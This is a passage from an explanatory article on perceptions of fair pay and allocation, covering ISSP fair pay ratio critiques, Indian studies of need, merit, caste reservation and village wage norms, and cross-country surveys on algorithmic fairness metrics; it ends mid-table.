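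All of this assumes that the ratio measures what people think is fair. In *A Universal Desire for More Equal Pay* (2014), Kiatpongsan and Norton used the ISSP's earlier data from 40 countries to argue that people across the political spectrum want similar, low levels of pay inequality. Pedersen and Mutz (2019), in *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality*, replied that the survey questions had created an illusion of agreement.

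Pedersen and Mutz's main objection is *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. ISSP respondents write down what they think a chairman earns just before they say what a chairman should earn. They analysed 23,096 answers from 2009. Respondents' political position and their view on whether income differences are too large together explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in (logged) fair pay ratios. Adding the perceived pay ratio raised this to 48 per cent. A respondent who perceived a pay ratio twice as high as another respondent did typically gave a fair ratio about 47 per cent higher.

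Anchoring could also explain the apparent consensus. People who object to inequality tend to think the current gap is wider, so they start from a higher number, cut it by more and name a fair ratio close to everyone else's. Among people who perceived the same gap, those who agreed most strongly that income differences are too large gave fair ratios about 36 per cent lower than those who disagreed most strongly.

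A correlation alone can't establish anchoring, since someone might reasonably believe that chairmen's pay should be halved, whatever it is. So Pedersen and Mutz also ran an experiment with 577 Americans. Asking about fair pay before actual pay made no significant difference. But people who first learned the true figures gave a typical fair ratio of about 30, compared with 11 to 15 in the other groups. Unlike the random starting numbers in classic anchoring experiments, these figures were informative, and some participants may have concluded from them that running a company is a bigger job than they had thought. Either way, the fair pay ratio depends on beliefs about pay as well as on fairness preferences.

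India's median is four times Norway's, and anchoring might explain the difference. For it to explain all of the difference, Indians would need to perceive a pay gap about 12 times as wide as Norwegians do, if the relationship in the 2009 data held between countries. That seems a lot, though it isn't impossible, and a smaller difference in perceptions could still explain part of it. Researchers could check this with the Indian answers on what the jobs do earn. Differences in perception matter elsewhere too. Ciani found in *Perceptions of inequality across OECD and EU countries* that the Swiss had come to disagree more about how far pay gaps should change, almost entirely because they disagreed more about how wide the gaps were.

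The second objection is *ratio bias*. People tend to see a gap as wider when it is expressed in large numbers, so $200,000 against $25,000 looks wider than "eight times as much". In the same experiment, the typical fair ratio was about 9 among people who answered in dollars and about 30 among those who answered in multiples. India's 8.0 therefore doesn't mean a typical Indian would say "eight times" if asked for a multiple. The ranking of countries still holds if the bias is equally strong everywhere, but Pedersen and Mutz tested only Americans.

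They also found that many people's answers contradicted each other. Of the people whose fair ratio was higher than their perceived ratio, 72 per cent still agreed that income differences were too large. Some of them may have been thinking of landlords or heirs rather than chairmen. But contradictions were much more common among people who accept inequality. Of those who disagreed that differences were too large, 69 per cent gave ratios that didn't match that view, compared with 10 per cent of those who agreed. The ratios may therefore be least reliable for people who accept inequality, which is a problem for any theory about this minority.

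### Taxes and the factory worker's place

Countries also word the question differently. The ISSP's 2009 instructions let newer participating countries use their customary pay period and choose whether to ask about pay before or after tax. In 2019, eighteen countries, including Norway and the United States, asked about pay before tax, and sixteen, including India, asked about pay after tax. Bechert and Osberg argue that taking a ratio removes such differences, but while it removes the currency and the pay period, it doesn't remove the effect of a tax that takes a larger share from the rich.

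If an Indian respondent wants the chairman to take home eight times what the worker does, and the chairman pays 30 per cent in tax while the worker pays none, the chairman must earn 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11.4, times as much before tax. So if respondents think about tax at all, a before-tax question would have widened the gap between India and Norway. The effect may be small in practice. Bechert and Osberg find countries where people were asked about before-tax pay at the top, middle and bottom of their ranking, and point out that people who think the rich avoid tax have little reason to adjust their answers.

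An unskilled factory worker also ranks differently in each society. Income per person, adjusted for prices, was $7,930 in India in 2019 and $61,602 in Sweden. A Swedish factory worker earns far more than an Indian one but ranks lower relative to others in the country. In India, as Bechert and Osberg note, many landless farm labourers are poorer than factory workers. A ratio of 8 between chairman and factory worker therefore leaves out the bottom of the Indian pay scale, and the ratio between chairman and farm labourer might well be higher. One small piece of evidence for this is that India was the only country where the median respondent thought a shop assistant should earn less than a factory worker, at 0.9 times as much.

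Correcting for these two problems would probably raise India's median further, so they can't explain why it is high. Anchoring is a more serious problem for the comparison.

### What researchers can repair

An obvious fix is to compare each person's fair ratio with the ratio they perceive. The respondent in Pune wants to cut a ratio of 40 to 8, a fivefold reduction. Carriero tested this measure on the 2019 data and presented the results at a conference (programme in ISSP 2022). Using it raised the explained share of variation in people's other attitudes to inequality by six percentage points, so the pay questions do contain useful information. But someone who wants to cut a ratio of 10 to 2 gets the same score as the Pune respondent, although the two accept very different levels of inequality.

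Carriero (2025), in *Should we care about pay ratios?*, then tested which adjustments would make the ratios more valid for comparing countries. The comparisons depended heavily on the adjustment chosen. Carriero concluded that researchers need to fix the problem when they collect the data, because later analysis can't fix it.

Carriero does not recommend abandoning the pay questions, because agree-or-disagree questions don't measure how much inequality people will tolerate. Bechert and Osberg report that in the 2019 survey, 71.0 per cent of Americans and 65.8 per cent of Norwegians agreed that income differences in their country were too large, even though Americans were judging a much more unequal country. Answers to agree-or-disagree questions can also reflect response styles, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement.

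According to GESIS's *ISSP 2019 "Social Inequality V"* (2022), the Indian survey reached 1,578 people in July and August 2022, three years late because of the pandemic, a delay that no adjustment can correct. It missed the combined international dataset, and Deshmukh (2023), in *International Social Survey Programme*, published the Indian data separately. Some other countries also finished late. The American interviews ended in May 2021 and Venezuela's in May 2022, while South Africa's had begun in November 2018. Bechert and Osberg's earlier article found low fair pay ratios among most people in every round from 1987 to 2019, so a three-year delay is unlikely to account for a fourfold difference. However, none of the seven countries in that article was as poor as India, and all but the last round came before the pandemic.

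### Where Indian households think they stand

If fair pay ratios depend on what people think others earn, it matters how well Indians know their country's income distribution. *(Perceptions of) Inequality, Demand for Redistribution, and Group-Specific Public Goods* (Bussolo and Dixit, 2023), a World Bank study, covered 116,061 Indian households in the summer of 2021. Interviewers showed people a bar of ten boxes, with the poorest tenth of households in the first box and the richest tenth in the last, and asked which box their household belonged in. The researchers compared the answers with the incomes the same households had reported over 23 months in 2019 and 2020.

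About 70 per cent of respondents placed themselves too low, 17 per cent too high and 12 per cent correctly. On average they were just over two boxes too low. The richest fifth made the largest errors, choosing box 5.2 on average when they belonged in 9.5. The poorest fifth chose 2.7, slightly above their true average of 1.5.

The sample was not nationally representative and leaned towards richer households. In a balanced sample the average true position would be 5.5, but here it was 6.1. That inflates the share who placed themselves too low, since people near the top have little room to err upwards. Bussolo and Dixit also cite an online survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of Indian respondents underestimated their position, so the size of the error depends heavily on who answers and how.

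People may also have been comparing themselves with their neighbours. The average household in Delhi belonged in box 9.0 nationally but chose 4.4, which would be sensible for a typical household within Delhi. The researchers also used incomes in rupees without adjusting for lower prices in villages. Respondents who think locally when placing their household may do the same when estimating a factory worker's pay.

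Half the households, picked at random, then learned their true position. This had no detectable effect on whether they saw the gap between rich and poor as a problem, or on whether they thought the government should reduce it. Even the roughly 16,000 respondents who had overestimated their position did not, on average, react to learning that they were poorer than they thought. Pedersen and Mutz's American participants, by contrast, gave much higher fair pay ratios once they knew the true pay figures. The two experiments differed in many ways, including the country, but a yes-or-no opinion may be harder to shift than an amount that people have to make up on the spot. If so, someone's fair pay ratio can change without any change in their fairness preference.

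Bussolo and Dixit offer another explanation for the lack of response. Many Indian communities pay jointly for festivals, kitchens and places of worship, and members may count these benefits when they judge how well off they are. In districts where households spent more on religious and social obligations, people placed themselves higher than people with the same income elsewhere. The gap between low-spending and high-spending districts was about as large as the gap associated with moving up one tenth in income. But the spending figures also include weddings, gifts and other private costs, and Bussolo and Dixit describe this analysis as exploratory. Asking people what they had in mind when they chose a box would test the explanation directly.

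## Need, merit and fair wages in Indian studies

Since the 1980s, researchers have asked Indian respondents about everyday pay decisions, such as which of two colleagues should get a bonus, or whether a farmer may pay less when work is scarce. Respondents often gave weight to need, which the $6 experiment can't detect. Villagers' answers about wage cuts resembled Canadians' in several respects.

### The needy worker and the better worker

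Suppose a manager has a ₹3,000 bonus to divide between Ravi, who does better work, and Sunil, whose child is ill. Dividing it by merit gives Ravi more, dividing it by need gives Sunil more, and dividing it equally gives each of them ₹1,500. If the manager instead has to cut the two men's combined pay by ₹3,000, a cut based on merit takes less from Ravi, and one based on need takes less from Sunil.

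Murphy-Berman, Berman and three co-authors (1984) and Berman, Murphy-Berman and Singh (1985) compared how Indians and Americans make such choices. In both studies, Indians based their choices on need more than Americans did, according to *Justice for All?*, Morris and Leung's 1999 review of research on culture and fairness.

People also tend to pay more attention to need when they divide a cut than when they divide a reward. Murphy-Berman, Berman and colleagues, in *Religious Attitudes and Perceptions of Justice*, looked for this pattern in a traditional Hindu community in India and found it only among highly religious people. This doesn't establish whether religious people favoured the needy more overall, but it shows that a pattern in an Indian average can come from only one part of a community.

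### Collectivism or scarcity

Psychologists often explain such national differences by *collectivism*, the degree to which a society puts the group before the individual. The explanation became popular after 1980, when Geert Hofstede compared countries on broad scales of values. The United States counts as highly individualistic in this research, and India, China and Indonesia count as collectivist.

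Kwok Leung suggested in 1988 that Indians favoured need over equal shares because of scarcity. Collectivism alone would lead people to favour equal shares, which help a group avoid quarrels. But where many people are poor, protecting someone from hardship may matter more than keeping the peace, so people show concern for the group by helping its neediest member.

The broader evidence that collectivism affects how people divide rewards is mixed. Morris and Leung describe experiments in which Chinese participants were generous to members of their own group, splitting a reward equally when they had contributed a lot themselves and in proportion to contributions when they had contributed little. But one study found no difference between Japanese, Korean and American participants, and in another, Indonesians and Americans both preferred proportional rewards to equal shares. Hui, Triandis and Yee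 measured collectivism in individual Chinese and American participants and found that the scores did not adequately explain the Chinese participants' generosity.

*Cross-cultural differences in perceptions of distributive justice* (Murphy-Berman and Berman, 2002) compared Hong Kong and Indonesia, which are both considered collectivist. Respondents read about someone who distributed resources by merit or by need, then rated that person. People in Hong Kong thought merit was fairer, while Indonesians thought need was fairer, which suggests that collectivism doesn't determine which principle people prefer.

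Hong Kong was far richer than Indonesia, so the result fits Leung's idea about scarcity. But the two places also differ in religion, schooling and the kinds of work people do, which could also explain the result. Religion can't fully explain such differences, though. *Perception of Justice and Fairness in Allocation of Organizational Resources* reports that among Muslim students who read similar scenarios, those from abroad endorsed need, while Malays considered equality and merit.

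The Hong Kong respondents also thought that the person who rewarded merit was less nice and more selfish than the one who rewarded need. The same respondent could therefore choose merit if asked what is fair, and need if asked what a kind manager would do. Two surveys that differ only in this wording could produce an apparent cultural difference.

Krishnan, in *Resource, Relationship and Scarcity in Reward Allocation in India*, tested scarcity directly by including it in scenarios for 76 female college students, and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence against Leung, because the sample was small and a line about a shortage can't reproduce the experience of living in a poor country.

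The students' choices depended mainly on what was being shared, and partly on the sharer's relationship to the recipients. They preferred merit in some cases and need in others, much as most people anywhere would give a medal to the fastest runner and medicine to the sickest patient. They also rated ignoring merit as most unfair, though not significantly more unfair than ignoring need, ignoring equality or breaking a promise. A survey that asks only about a bonus could therefore miss much of what Indians think about need.

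### When equal shares are a compromise

In *Reward and Punishment Allocation in the Indian Culture*, Krishnan, Varma and Pandey (2009) gave Indian respondents a scenario with one needy and one meritorious recipient. Respondents clearly preferred equality to both need and merit, although several earlier Indian studies had found a strong preference for need.

Krishnan and her co-authors suggest that respondents were combining the claims of merit and need. Suppose Ravi would get ₹2,000 and Sunil ₹1,000 on merit alone, and the reverse on need alone. Someone who thinks both claims count equally would take the average and give each man ₹1,500, as would an egalitarian. To tell them apart, a researcher could add a third worker with a poor record and no special need. The egalitarian would give her a third of the money, and the person weighing merit and need would give her less.

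The evidence for this interpretation is indirect because it comes from a second study, about punishment, and sentencing an offender is a different task from sharing a bonus. Respondents in that study rated need and merit as similarly important in deciding what was fair.

The researchers also varied whether a person's need or merit came from their own actions or from outside circumstances, but this did not have the expected effects. Indian spectators in the 60-country experiment were similarly indifferent to whether luck or productivity had produced a gap. However, a scenario can also fail to produce an effect because respondents hardly notice the detail that changed.

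In an experiment reported in *Gender and distributional preferences* (Sharma, 2015), 238 students in Delhi divided real earnings between themselves and a partner, whereas the choices described above cost respondents nothing. Everyone first took a 20-question reasoning test. The top-scoring half of each room earned ₹400 each and the rest earned ₹200 each. Each student then learned what both partners had earned and decided how much of the combined sum to keep, knowing that a coin toss would determine which partner's decisions counted.

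| Student's earnings | Partner's earnings | Share the student had earned | Average share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹400 | ₹200 | 67% | 78.8% |
| ₹400 | ₹400 | 50% | 73.9% |
| ₹200 | ₹200 | 50% | 72.1% |
| ₹200 | ₹400 | 33% | 60.2% |

In every row, students kept more than they had earned, but they took performance into account. From the bottom row to the top, the share they had earned rises by 33 percentage points and the share they kept rises by 19. The clearest effect was among low earners, who kept about 12 points less when their partner had done better on the test than when both had done badly. In separate analyses of men and women, earnings made a significant difference only among women.

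Sharma classifies most of the students as egalitarian, meritocratic or selfish, and finds that they tended to apply whichever view of fairness suited their own position. About 43 per cent studied economics, and economics students kept roughly 11 points more than the others, so a group with fewer of them might have been more generous. The experiment had no version in which a lottery set the earnings, so these students might have respected ₹400 that a partner won by luck just as much as ₹400 that a partner earned.

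### Caste and reservation

In the scenario, Ravi is defined as better at his job than Sunil. But when an Indian employer chooses between real candidates, people often disagree about what merit is, and caste is a large part of the reason. Castes are hereditary groups that Hindu society traditionally ranked and associated with particular occupations, and most Indians still marry within their own caste. Higher castes treated the people at the bottom, now often called Dalits, as untouchable, and kept many of them out of schools, temples and better-paid work.

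*Reservation* is India's system of quotas in public jobs, education and legislatures for disadvantaged castes and other groups. Of the posts it fills by nationwide open competition, the central government reserves 15 per cent for Scheduled Castes (the official term for Dalit castes), 7.5 per cent for Scheduled Tribes and 27 per cent for Other Backward Classes (castes and communities that the state considers socially and educationally disadvantaged). Since 2019 it has reserved another 10 per cent for poorer people outside these groups.

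The policy has a basis in India's constitution. In a review of Marc Galanter's book *Competing Equalities* (1984), Power described India and the United States as the only major nations to have carried out constitutional commitments to large numbers of disadvantaged citizens. India's constitution states these commitments more explicitly than the US Constitution does.

Suppose two candidates compete for one clerical post. Aditi scores 82 on the exam after a year of private coaching. Kiran, a Dalit candidate from a village school, scores 78 and gets the post through a quota. Critics say that Aditi earned the job and that quotas can favour a well-off Dalit family over a poor upper-caste one. Supporters reply that scoring 78 from a village school may take more ability and effort than scoring 82 with a coach, and that Kiran's family had worse schools because of how other castes had treated them.

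Both sides can appeal to merit because they disagree about whether the exam measures it. The Chinese students in the experiment by Belguise and colleagues made a related judgment when they gave more to a loser whom the researchers had obstructed. Other arguments for reservation have little to do with merit. Some supporters want public offices to include people from every community, and others see the quotas as compensation for past exclusion.

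Reservation also differs from a rule of need, because candidates qualify for the Scheduled Caste quota through their community, whatever their income. A person could, without contradiction, give Sunil the larger bonus because his child is ill and oppose caste quotas, or give it to Ravi and support them. Answers to the bonus question are therefore a poor guide to what Indians think about reservation.

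Pandey and Singh (1997), in *Allocation Criterion as a Function of Situational Factors and Caste*, came closer to the public debate. They asked 148 people from upper, middle and lower castes to rate the factors that may influence decisions such as admissions, including educational qualifications, economic condition and caste. But a respondent could have rated caste highly because it does affect admissions, while thinking it should not.

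### When a wage cut is fair

Most farm labourers in India work by the day, often for landowners in their own village. At any given time, each village tends to have one going rate for men and another for women. In *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets*, Kaur (2014) asked 196 labourers and 200 employers, all working men, whether various pay decisions were fair. They came from 34 villages in Orissa (now Odisha) and Madhya Pradesh.

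Kaur modelled the questions on those that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone for *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. The researchers concluded that people judge a wage or price against a familiar reference point, usually the most recent one. Workers feel entitled to their current wage, and people accept that a firm is entitled to its usual profit. People therefore think it fair for an employer to cut pay to avoid a loss, but not just because workers have become desperate for jobs.

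The table shows the percentage in each place who considered a decision unfair. The scenarios match in outline, though the sums and details differ.

| Decision | Toronto and Vancouver | Indian villages |
|---|---|---|
| After a factory closes nearby, an employer pays the same worker less | 83 | 62 |
| After a factory closes nearby, an employer hires a different worker for less | 27 | 55 |
| Employers cut wages when there is no inflation | 62 | 64 |
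| Employers raise wages by less than inflation | 22 | 9 |
| An employer asks applicants for their lowest acceptable wage and hires the cheapest | 64 | 61 |

Both groups objected far more to a nominal wage cut than to a similar loss through inflation. In her introduction, Kaur contrasts the 62 per cent who objected to a wage cut after a rise in unemployment with the 9 per cent who objected to a loss through inflation, but these figures come from different scenarios. Her drought scenario allows a proper comparison because all three versions reduce the wage's buying power by about 5 per cent.

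| Change in daily wage | Change in prices | All | Labourers | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ₹100 to ₹95 | None | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| Stays at ₹100 | Up 5% | 38% | 53% | 23% |
| ₹100 to ₹105 | Up 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |

Economists call this *money illusion*, meaning that people respond more to the number of rupees than to what the rupees will buy. When the wage stayed at ₹100, labourers were less prone to it than employers, and just over half of the labourers considered the unchanged wage unfair. They have good reason to watch prices, and Kaur reports that workers often mention the cost of food and clothing when they negotiate.

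The two countries differ most on lower pay for a new worker (second row of the first table). Most Canadian respondents accepted it, while most of the Indian villagers did not. Replacing the worker reduced objections by 56 percentage points in Canada and by 7 points in India, and the Indian reduction is small enough to be due to chance.

A likely reason is that the Canadians thought the wage belonged to the employee, who had worked in the shop for six months. In an Indian village, where a farmer hires workers for a day or two at a time, the wage belongs to the job, and anyone who does it should get the going rate. Both groups may therefore share the principle that employers should respect an established wage, but apply it to different working arrangements.

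Canadian and Indian respondents may also differ on whether an employer's losses justify a wage cut. In Canada, 77 per cent considered a 5 per cent cut unfair when the company was making money, but only 32 per cent did when it was losing money. In India, 64 per cent objected to a 5 per cent cut in a drought year, when farmers would have poorer harvests, as did 58 per cent of the employers surveyed. But a poor harvest doesn't necessarily mean a loss, and 61 per cent of Canadians objected to a 10 per cent cut when a small company's business was just not growing as it had before.

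Kahneman and colleagues expected people elsewhere to also dislike employers and sellers who exploit their market power, though they thought the detailed rules of fairness might vary. The Indian answers fit that prediction fairly well, but the samples are very different. The Canadian surveys from 1984 and 1985 included equal numbers of men and women, whereas Kaur's respondents were all men and half were employers.

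Some of these wage questions also involve need. When a farmer lowered wages to pay for his sick son's treatment, 79 per cent of respondents considered it unfair, and employers objected even more often than labourers. In another case, a farmer offered ₹110, when the going rate was ₹120, to a labourer who badly needed money. Overall, 53 per cent objected, but only 47 per cent of the labourers did. Some of them may have thought a poorly paid day's work was better for that man than none.

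Respondents expected workers to react to how an employer treated them. Kaur described a labourer called Balu, who urgently needs money for his family and accepts a day's weeding. If the farmer paid the going rate of ₹120, 55 per cent thought Balu would weed more carefully than usual and 1 per cent thought he would be less careful. If the farmer paid ₹100, 6 per cent thought he would be more careful and 40 per cent thought he would be less careful.

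Actual wages behave much as these answers suggest. Kaur compared wages and rainfall in more than 600 Indian districts between 1956 and 2009. Wages rose in years of heavy early monsoon rain, which increases demand for farm labour, but did not fall in droughts. They also stayed up the year after a good monsoon, when farm employment was about 9 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. When inflation was above 6 per cent, Kaur could no longer detect this after-effect, because employers could let rising prices reduce the real wage without cutting the sum they paid.

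This makes the survey answers more credible, since villagers seem to follow the rules they endorse, but it doesn't prove that a sense of fairness keeps wages up. As Kaur points out, labourers might simply dislike wage cuts, or they might use the idea of a fair wage to stop one another from working for less.

### Working for less than the going rate

*Scabs* (Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy, 2018) reports a survey of farm labourers in which over 80 per cent said it was unacceptable for an unemployed worker to offer to work below the going rate. About 80 per cent said other workers would be angry with someone who took a job below that rate.

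The researchers then tested what people did when offered a real job. They worked with local farmers to offer a day's work to 502 labourers across 183 villages in Odisha during the lean season, when jobs are scarce. Each village was randomly assigned either the going rate or a wage 10 per cent below it. The farmers made each offer either inside the labourer's home or outside in the street, where neighbours could hear.

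About 26 per cent of labourers accepted a job at the going rate, with no detectable difference when neighbours could hear. At the lower wage, 18 per cent accepted in private, but only about 4 per cent did so in public. Among those who regularly did farm work, about 26 per cent accepted the lower wage in private and 1.8 per cent in public. Refusing the lower wage meant giving up a day's pay equal to 38 per cent of average weekly earnings at that time of year.

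Labourers might have refused in public because they were ashamed to look desperate. To test whether they also had reason to fear punishment, Breza and colleagues ran a game in other villages. Players learned that an anonymous worker had accepted a job, either at the going rate or for 10 per cent less, and could give up some of their own money to reduce the worker's. No player punished a worker who had accepted the going rate, but 37 per cent of the time players punished a worker who had accepted less. Those who punished gave up about 7 per cent of an average day's earnings to take away more than a third of a day's earnings from the worker.

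Players also punished workers from distant villages, who could not have competed with them for jobs. This suggests that many labourers sincerely disapprove of undercutting, and not only to protect their own wages. The private acceptances are compatible with that, since a person who is short of food may take a job he believes it is wrong to take. But they show that what a labourer considers fair can be a poor predictor of what he will do when nobody is watching.

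Workers who keep to the going rate act somewhat like an informal trade union. In Microeconomic Insights' *Nominal wage rigidity in village labor markets*, Kaur warns that weakening this norm might create jobs but leave labourers worse off, because they would lose bargaining power with employers.

Caste may affect how well the norm holds. Breza and colleagues used the mix of castes among a district's farm labourers as a rough measure of social cohesion, assuming that workers from many different castes find it harder to pressure one another. Wages fell less readily in the more cohesive districts, and employment rose and fell more sharply there. This is only a correlation, and districts with a different mix of castes may differ in other ways.

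## When people call an algorithm's allocation fair

In the studies described so far, a person decided who got the money or the job. Many employers now leave part of that decision to software, which screens applicants, assigns tasks or helps plan pay. When researchers asked people in China, France, Japan and the United States to choose a fair rule for such decisions, the most popular rule differed between countries. But more than half of the respondents failed a comprehension test on the rules, and other studies suggest that how a question is set up can change which rule people choose.

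### Twenty jobs and two groups

Suppose an employer has 20 jobs to fill. Group A has 60 applicants, of whom 30 are qualified, and Group B has 40, of whom 10 are qualified. The employer can tell who is qualified and hires only them. The table shows how many jobs each group would get under four fairness metrics.

| Metric | What must be equal in both groups | Jobs for Group A | Jobs for Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
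| Quantitative parity | Number of people hired | 10 | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants hired | 12 | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants hired | 15 | 5 |
| Equalized odds | Share of qualified applicants hired, and share of unqualified applicants hired | 15 | 5 |

Under demographic parity, the employer hires 20 per cent of each group, but 40 per cent of the qualified people in Group A (12 of 30) and 80 per cent of those in Group B (8 of 10). Under equal opportunity, the employer hires half of the qualified people in each group, which is 25 per cent of all applicants in Group A and 12.5 per cent in Group B.

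No other split satisfies both metrics. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers hired from each group. Demographic parity requires *a*/60 = *b*/40, so *a* = 1.5*b*. Equal opportunity requires *a*/30 = *b*/10, so *a* = 3*b*. Both hold only if *a* and *b* are zero, which means the employer hires nobody. The conflict arises because half of Group A is qualified but only a quarter of Group B is.

An employer can avoid this conflict by hiring some unqualified people. Suppose the employer hires 12 qualified people from Group A, and 4 qualified and 4 unqualified people from Group B. That is 20 per cent of the applicants and 40 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group. But the employer has turned away 24 qualified people while hiring 4 unqualified ones. The split also violates equalized odds, because 4 of the 30 unqualified people in Group B got jobs and none of the 30 in Group A did.

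To satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together, the employer would have to ignore qualifications. Equalized odds requires qualified applicants to have the same chance of a job, *t*, in both groups, and unqualified applicants to have the same chance, *f*, in both groups. The employer then hires a share 0.5*t* + 0.5*f* of Group A and 0.25*t* + 0.75*f* of Group B. Demographic parity requires these shares to be equal, which is true only if *t* = *f*. A lottery would meet this condition, but on average only 8 of the 20 people hired would be qualified.

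Real employers rarely know who is qualified when they hire, and they never find out how the people they rejected would have performed. Equal opportunity and equalized odds therefore depend on a judgment about what counts as a qualification. Critics and supporters of reservation disagree about this too.

### Choices in four countries

Early surveys on these metrics were small and usually covered one country. In 2019, Srivastava and colleagues asked 100 people about software that predicts crime or skin cancer, and most of their choices matched demographic parity. In 2023, Sengewald and colleagues found that 258 people viewed equalized odds favourably for recruitment.

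Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries, matching the population by age and gender. Respondents read about three decisions:

- A sales company is hiring. Far more men than women have applied, and in the past men have sold more in their first year.
- A teacher is giving an award for student art. Some students have parents who are artists and may have helped them.
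- A manager is choosing mid-year award winners. There are more men on the staff, but women have had higher sales by the end of past years.

The questionnaire used plain names for the metrics, such as "equal number" for quantitative parity and "equal ratio" for demographic parity. Respondents said how much they agreed with using each metric, then chose the best one or proposed another rule.

Equalized odds was the most popular metric in China, quantitative parity in France, and equal opportunity in Japan and the United States. The favourite in China varied with the scenario. Many Japanese respondents rejected all four metrics for the art award, apparently because they thought the parents' jobs should not affect it.

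The difference between China and the other two non-European countries may be small in practice. Equalized odds includes equal opportunity, and in the 20-job example both metrics lead to the same hires. Lay people also find equalized odds hard to understand, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that some respondents didn't distinguish between the two. France differs more clearly from the other three countries, since people there favoured equal numbers, while people in the other three favoured rules that take qualifications into account.

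The French result, however, rests on the weakest data. Respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions about the metrics, and the researchers analysed only those who got at least four right. With four options per question, someone guessing at random would pass about 11 per cent of the time. If everyone either understood the metrics fully or guessed, the number of lucky guessers among those who passed would be substantial:

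| Country | Passed the test (of 1,000) | Estimated share of these who had guessed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | 12% |
| France | 241 | 40% |
| Japan | 496 | 13% |
| United States | 284 | 32% |

People who don't understand the options may choose the simplest one or the first on the list, and quantitative parity was both. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also suggest that French respondents may be used to affirmative action that aims for balanced numbers. Showing the options in random order would help tell these explanations apart.

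The English questionnaire, as printed in the paper, also mistakenly gives the definition of "equal number" for "equal ratio", although the example next to it is correct. If American respondents saw this version, some may have misunderstood demographic parity.

People's choices varied more by country than by any personal attribute. Men leaned slightly towards demographic parity and women towards equalized odds. Religious and non-religious people in the same country made similar choices, while people of the same religion in different countries often disagreed. Ethnicity had no consistent effect across countries, and French law prevented the researchers from asking about it in France.

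Education may account for part of the gap between countries. Respondents who had not finished high school chose quantitative parity relatively often, and 69 per cent of the Chinese sample had at least a bachelor's degree, against 27 per cent of the Japanese sample. The survey included only 19 Hindus among its 4,000 respondents, and Sasaki and colleagues recommend extending it to places where Hinduism or Islam is the main religion.

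They had expected China to resemble Japan, and France to resemble the United States, but Japan and the United States were more alike. Studies that compare broad regions could miss such patterns. Connolly, for example, surveyed 291 people in Eastern and Western countries about the use of AI in performance reviews, but comparing East with West would not reveal a difference between Japan and China.

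Other recent cross-country studies address different questions. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between AI systems with different traits in medicine, finance or education. The researchers recruited 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia through one online platform and 205 in China through another, so differences between China and the other countries could partly reflect who uses each platform. In their study of hiring, *The Impact of AI Usage in HRM on Interpersonal Justice*, Moritz, Zahs and colleagues (2025) found that people associated AI with innovation, Germans more strongly than Indians, but people who consider an employer innovative may not consider it fair.

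### Would people choose the same metric again?

If people had settled views about metrics, they would probably apply them consistently to similar decisions. In the four-country survey, between 30 and 40 per cent of respondents in each country chose the same metric in all three scenarios. Sasaki and colleagues were surprised that choices for hiring and for the sales award, which both concern work and gender, matched only about half the time. Still, if people had chosen at random from the five options, only 4 per cent would have given the same answer all three times. Some of the consistent respondents had a real preference, but others may have ticked the same box each time to save effort.

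People may also have good reasons to switch. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without expertise in AI chose metrics for particular features of applicants, such as credit history or gender. One participant picked four different metrics for four features. The second most common choice overall was to write their own definition of fairness. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) describes a study of a job-matching system in which respondents fell into five clusters. Two had no particular preference for fairness metrics, and the other three favoured different ones. The most popular metric in a country could therefore be the choice of only a minority.

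In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether guidance changes people's choices. They asked 109 science and engineering students in Zurich to judge an imaginary American employment agency that used a model to decide which Black and white job seekers would receive coaching. About half of the students simply chose one of four metrics for comparing the two groups.

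The other students answered two questions instead. The first was whether the people who benefit are everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find work, or everyone the model classifies correctly. The second was whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find work after coaching. Their answers together determined the metric.

| What the metric compares between groups | Students without guidance (54) | Students with guidance (55) |
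|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that were correct | 19 | 6 |
| Share of job seekers who got coaching (demographic parity) | 14 | 8 |
| Share who got coaching among those who would find work (equal opportunity) | 17 | 31 |
| Share of all job seekers who got coaching and found work | 4 | 10 |

Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance helps people make more informed choices, but the format of the guided version could explain why more students ended up with equal opportunity. Whatever a student said about who benefits, one of the two answers to the next question led to equal opportunity, so a student who clicked at random would have ended up with it half the time, compared with a quarter of the time without guidance. The guided students' choices were statistically indistinguishable from random clicking. The researchers emphasise the last metric in the table, but its rise from 4 students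 to 10 could be due to chance.

Guidance made no significant difference to how fair the students considered the agency's decisions, but ratings varied with the metric they chose. Students who compared correct predictions found a gap of 5 percentage points between Black and white job seekers and rated the decisions 4.2 out of 7 for fairness on average. Those who chose the last metric found a gap of 23 points and gave an average rating of 2.5. The researchers infer that people react to the size of the gap. This is plausible, but the students chose their own metric, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

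Kandul and colleagues compared different people, so they can't show whether one person would give the same answer twice. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same respondents the same question again a few weeks later.

People's judgments of an algorithm also depend on their beliefs about the world, as Meera's and Arun's views on taxes did. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) reports that 85 people's judgments of a medical algorithm depended on what they thought had caused the differences between groups. Two people who endorse the same principle could still choose different metrics if one thinks Group B has fewer qualified applicants because of worse schools and the other thinks its members have put in less effort.

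### What the software may take into account

Fairness metrics compare results between groups, but people may also object to the information that software uses about an individual. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, using a small Amazon Mechanical Turk job identifying dog breeds in photographs. They described three hiring programs to American participants.

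| Information the program used | Stated accuracy, smaller gaps | Stated accuracy, larger gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of dog breeds | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| Test score, eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Test score, eyesight, age, and parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

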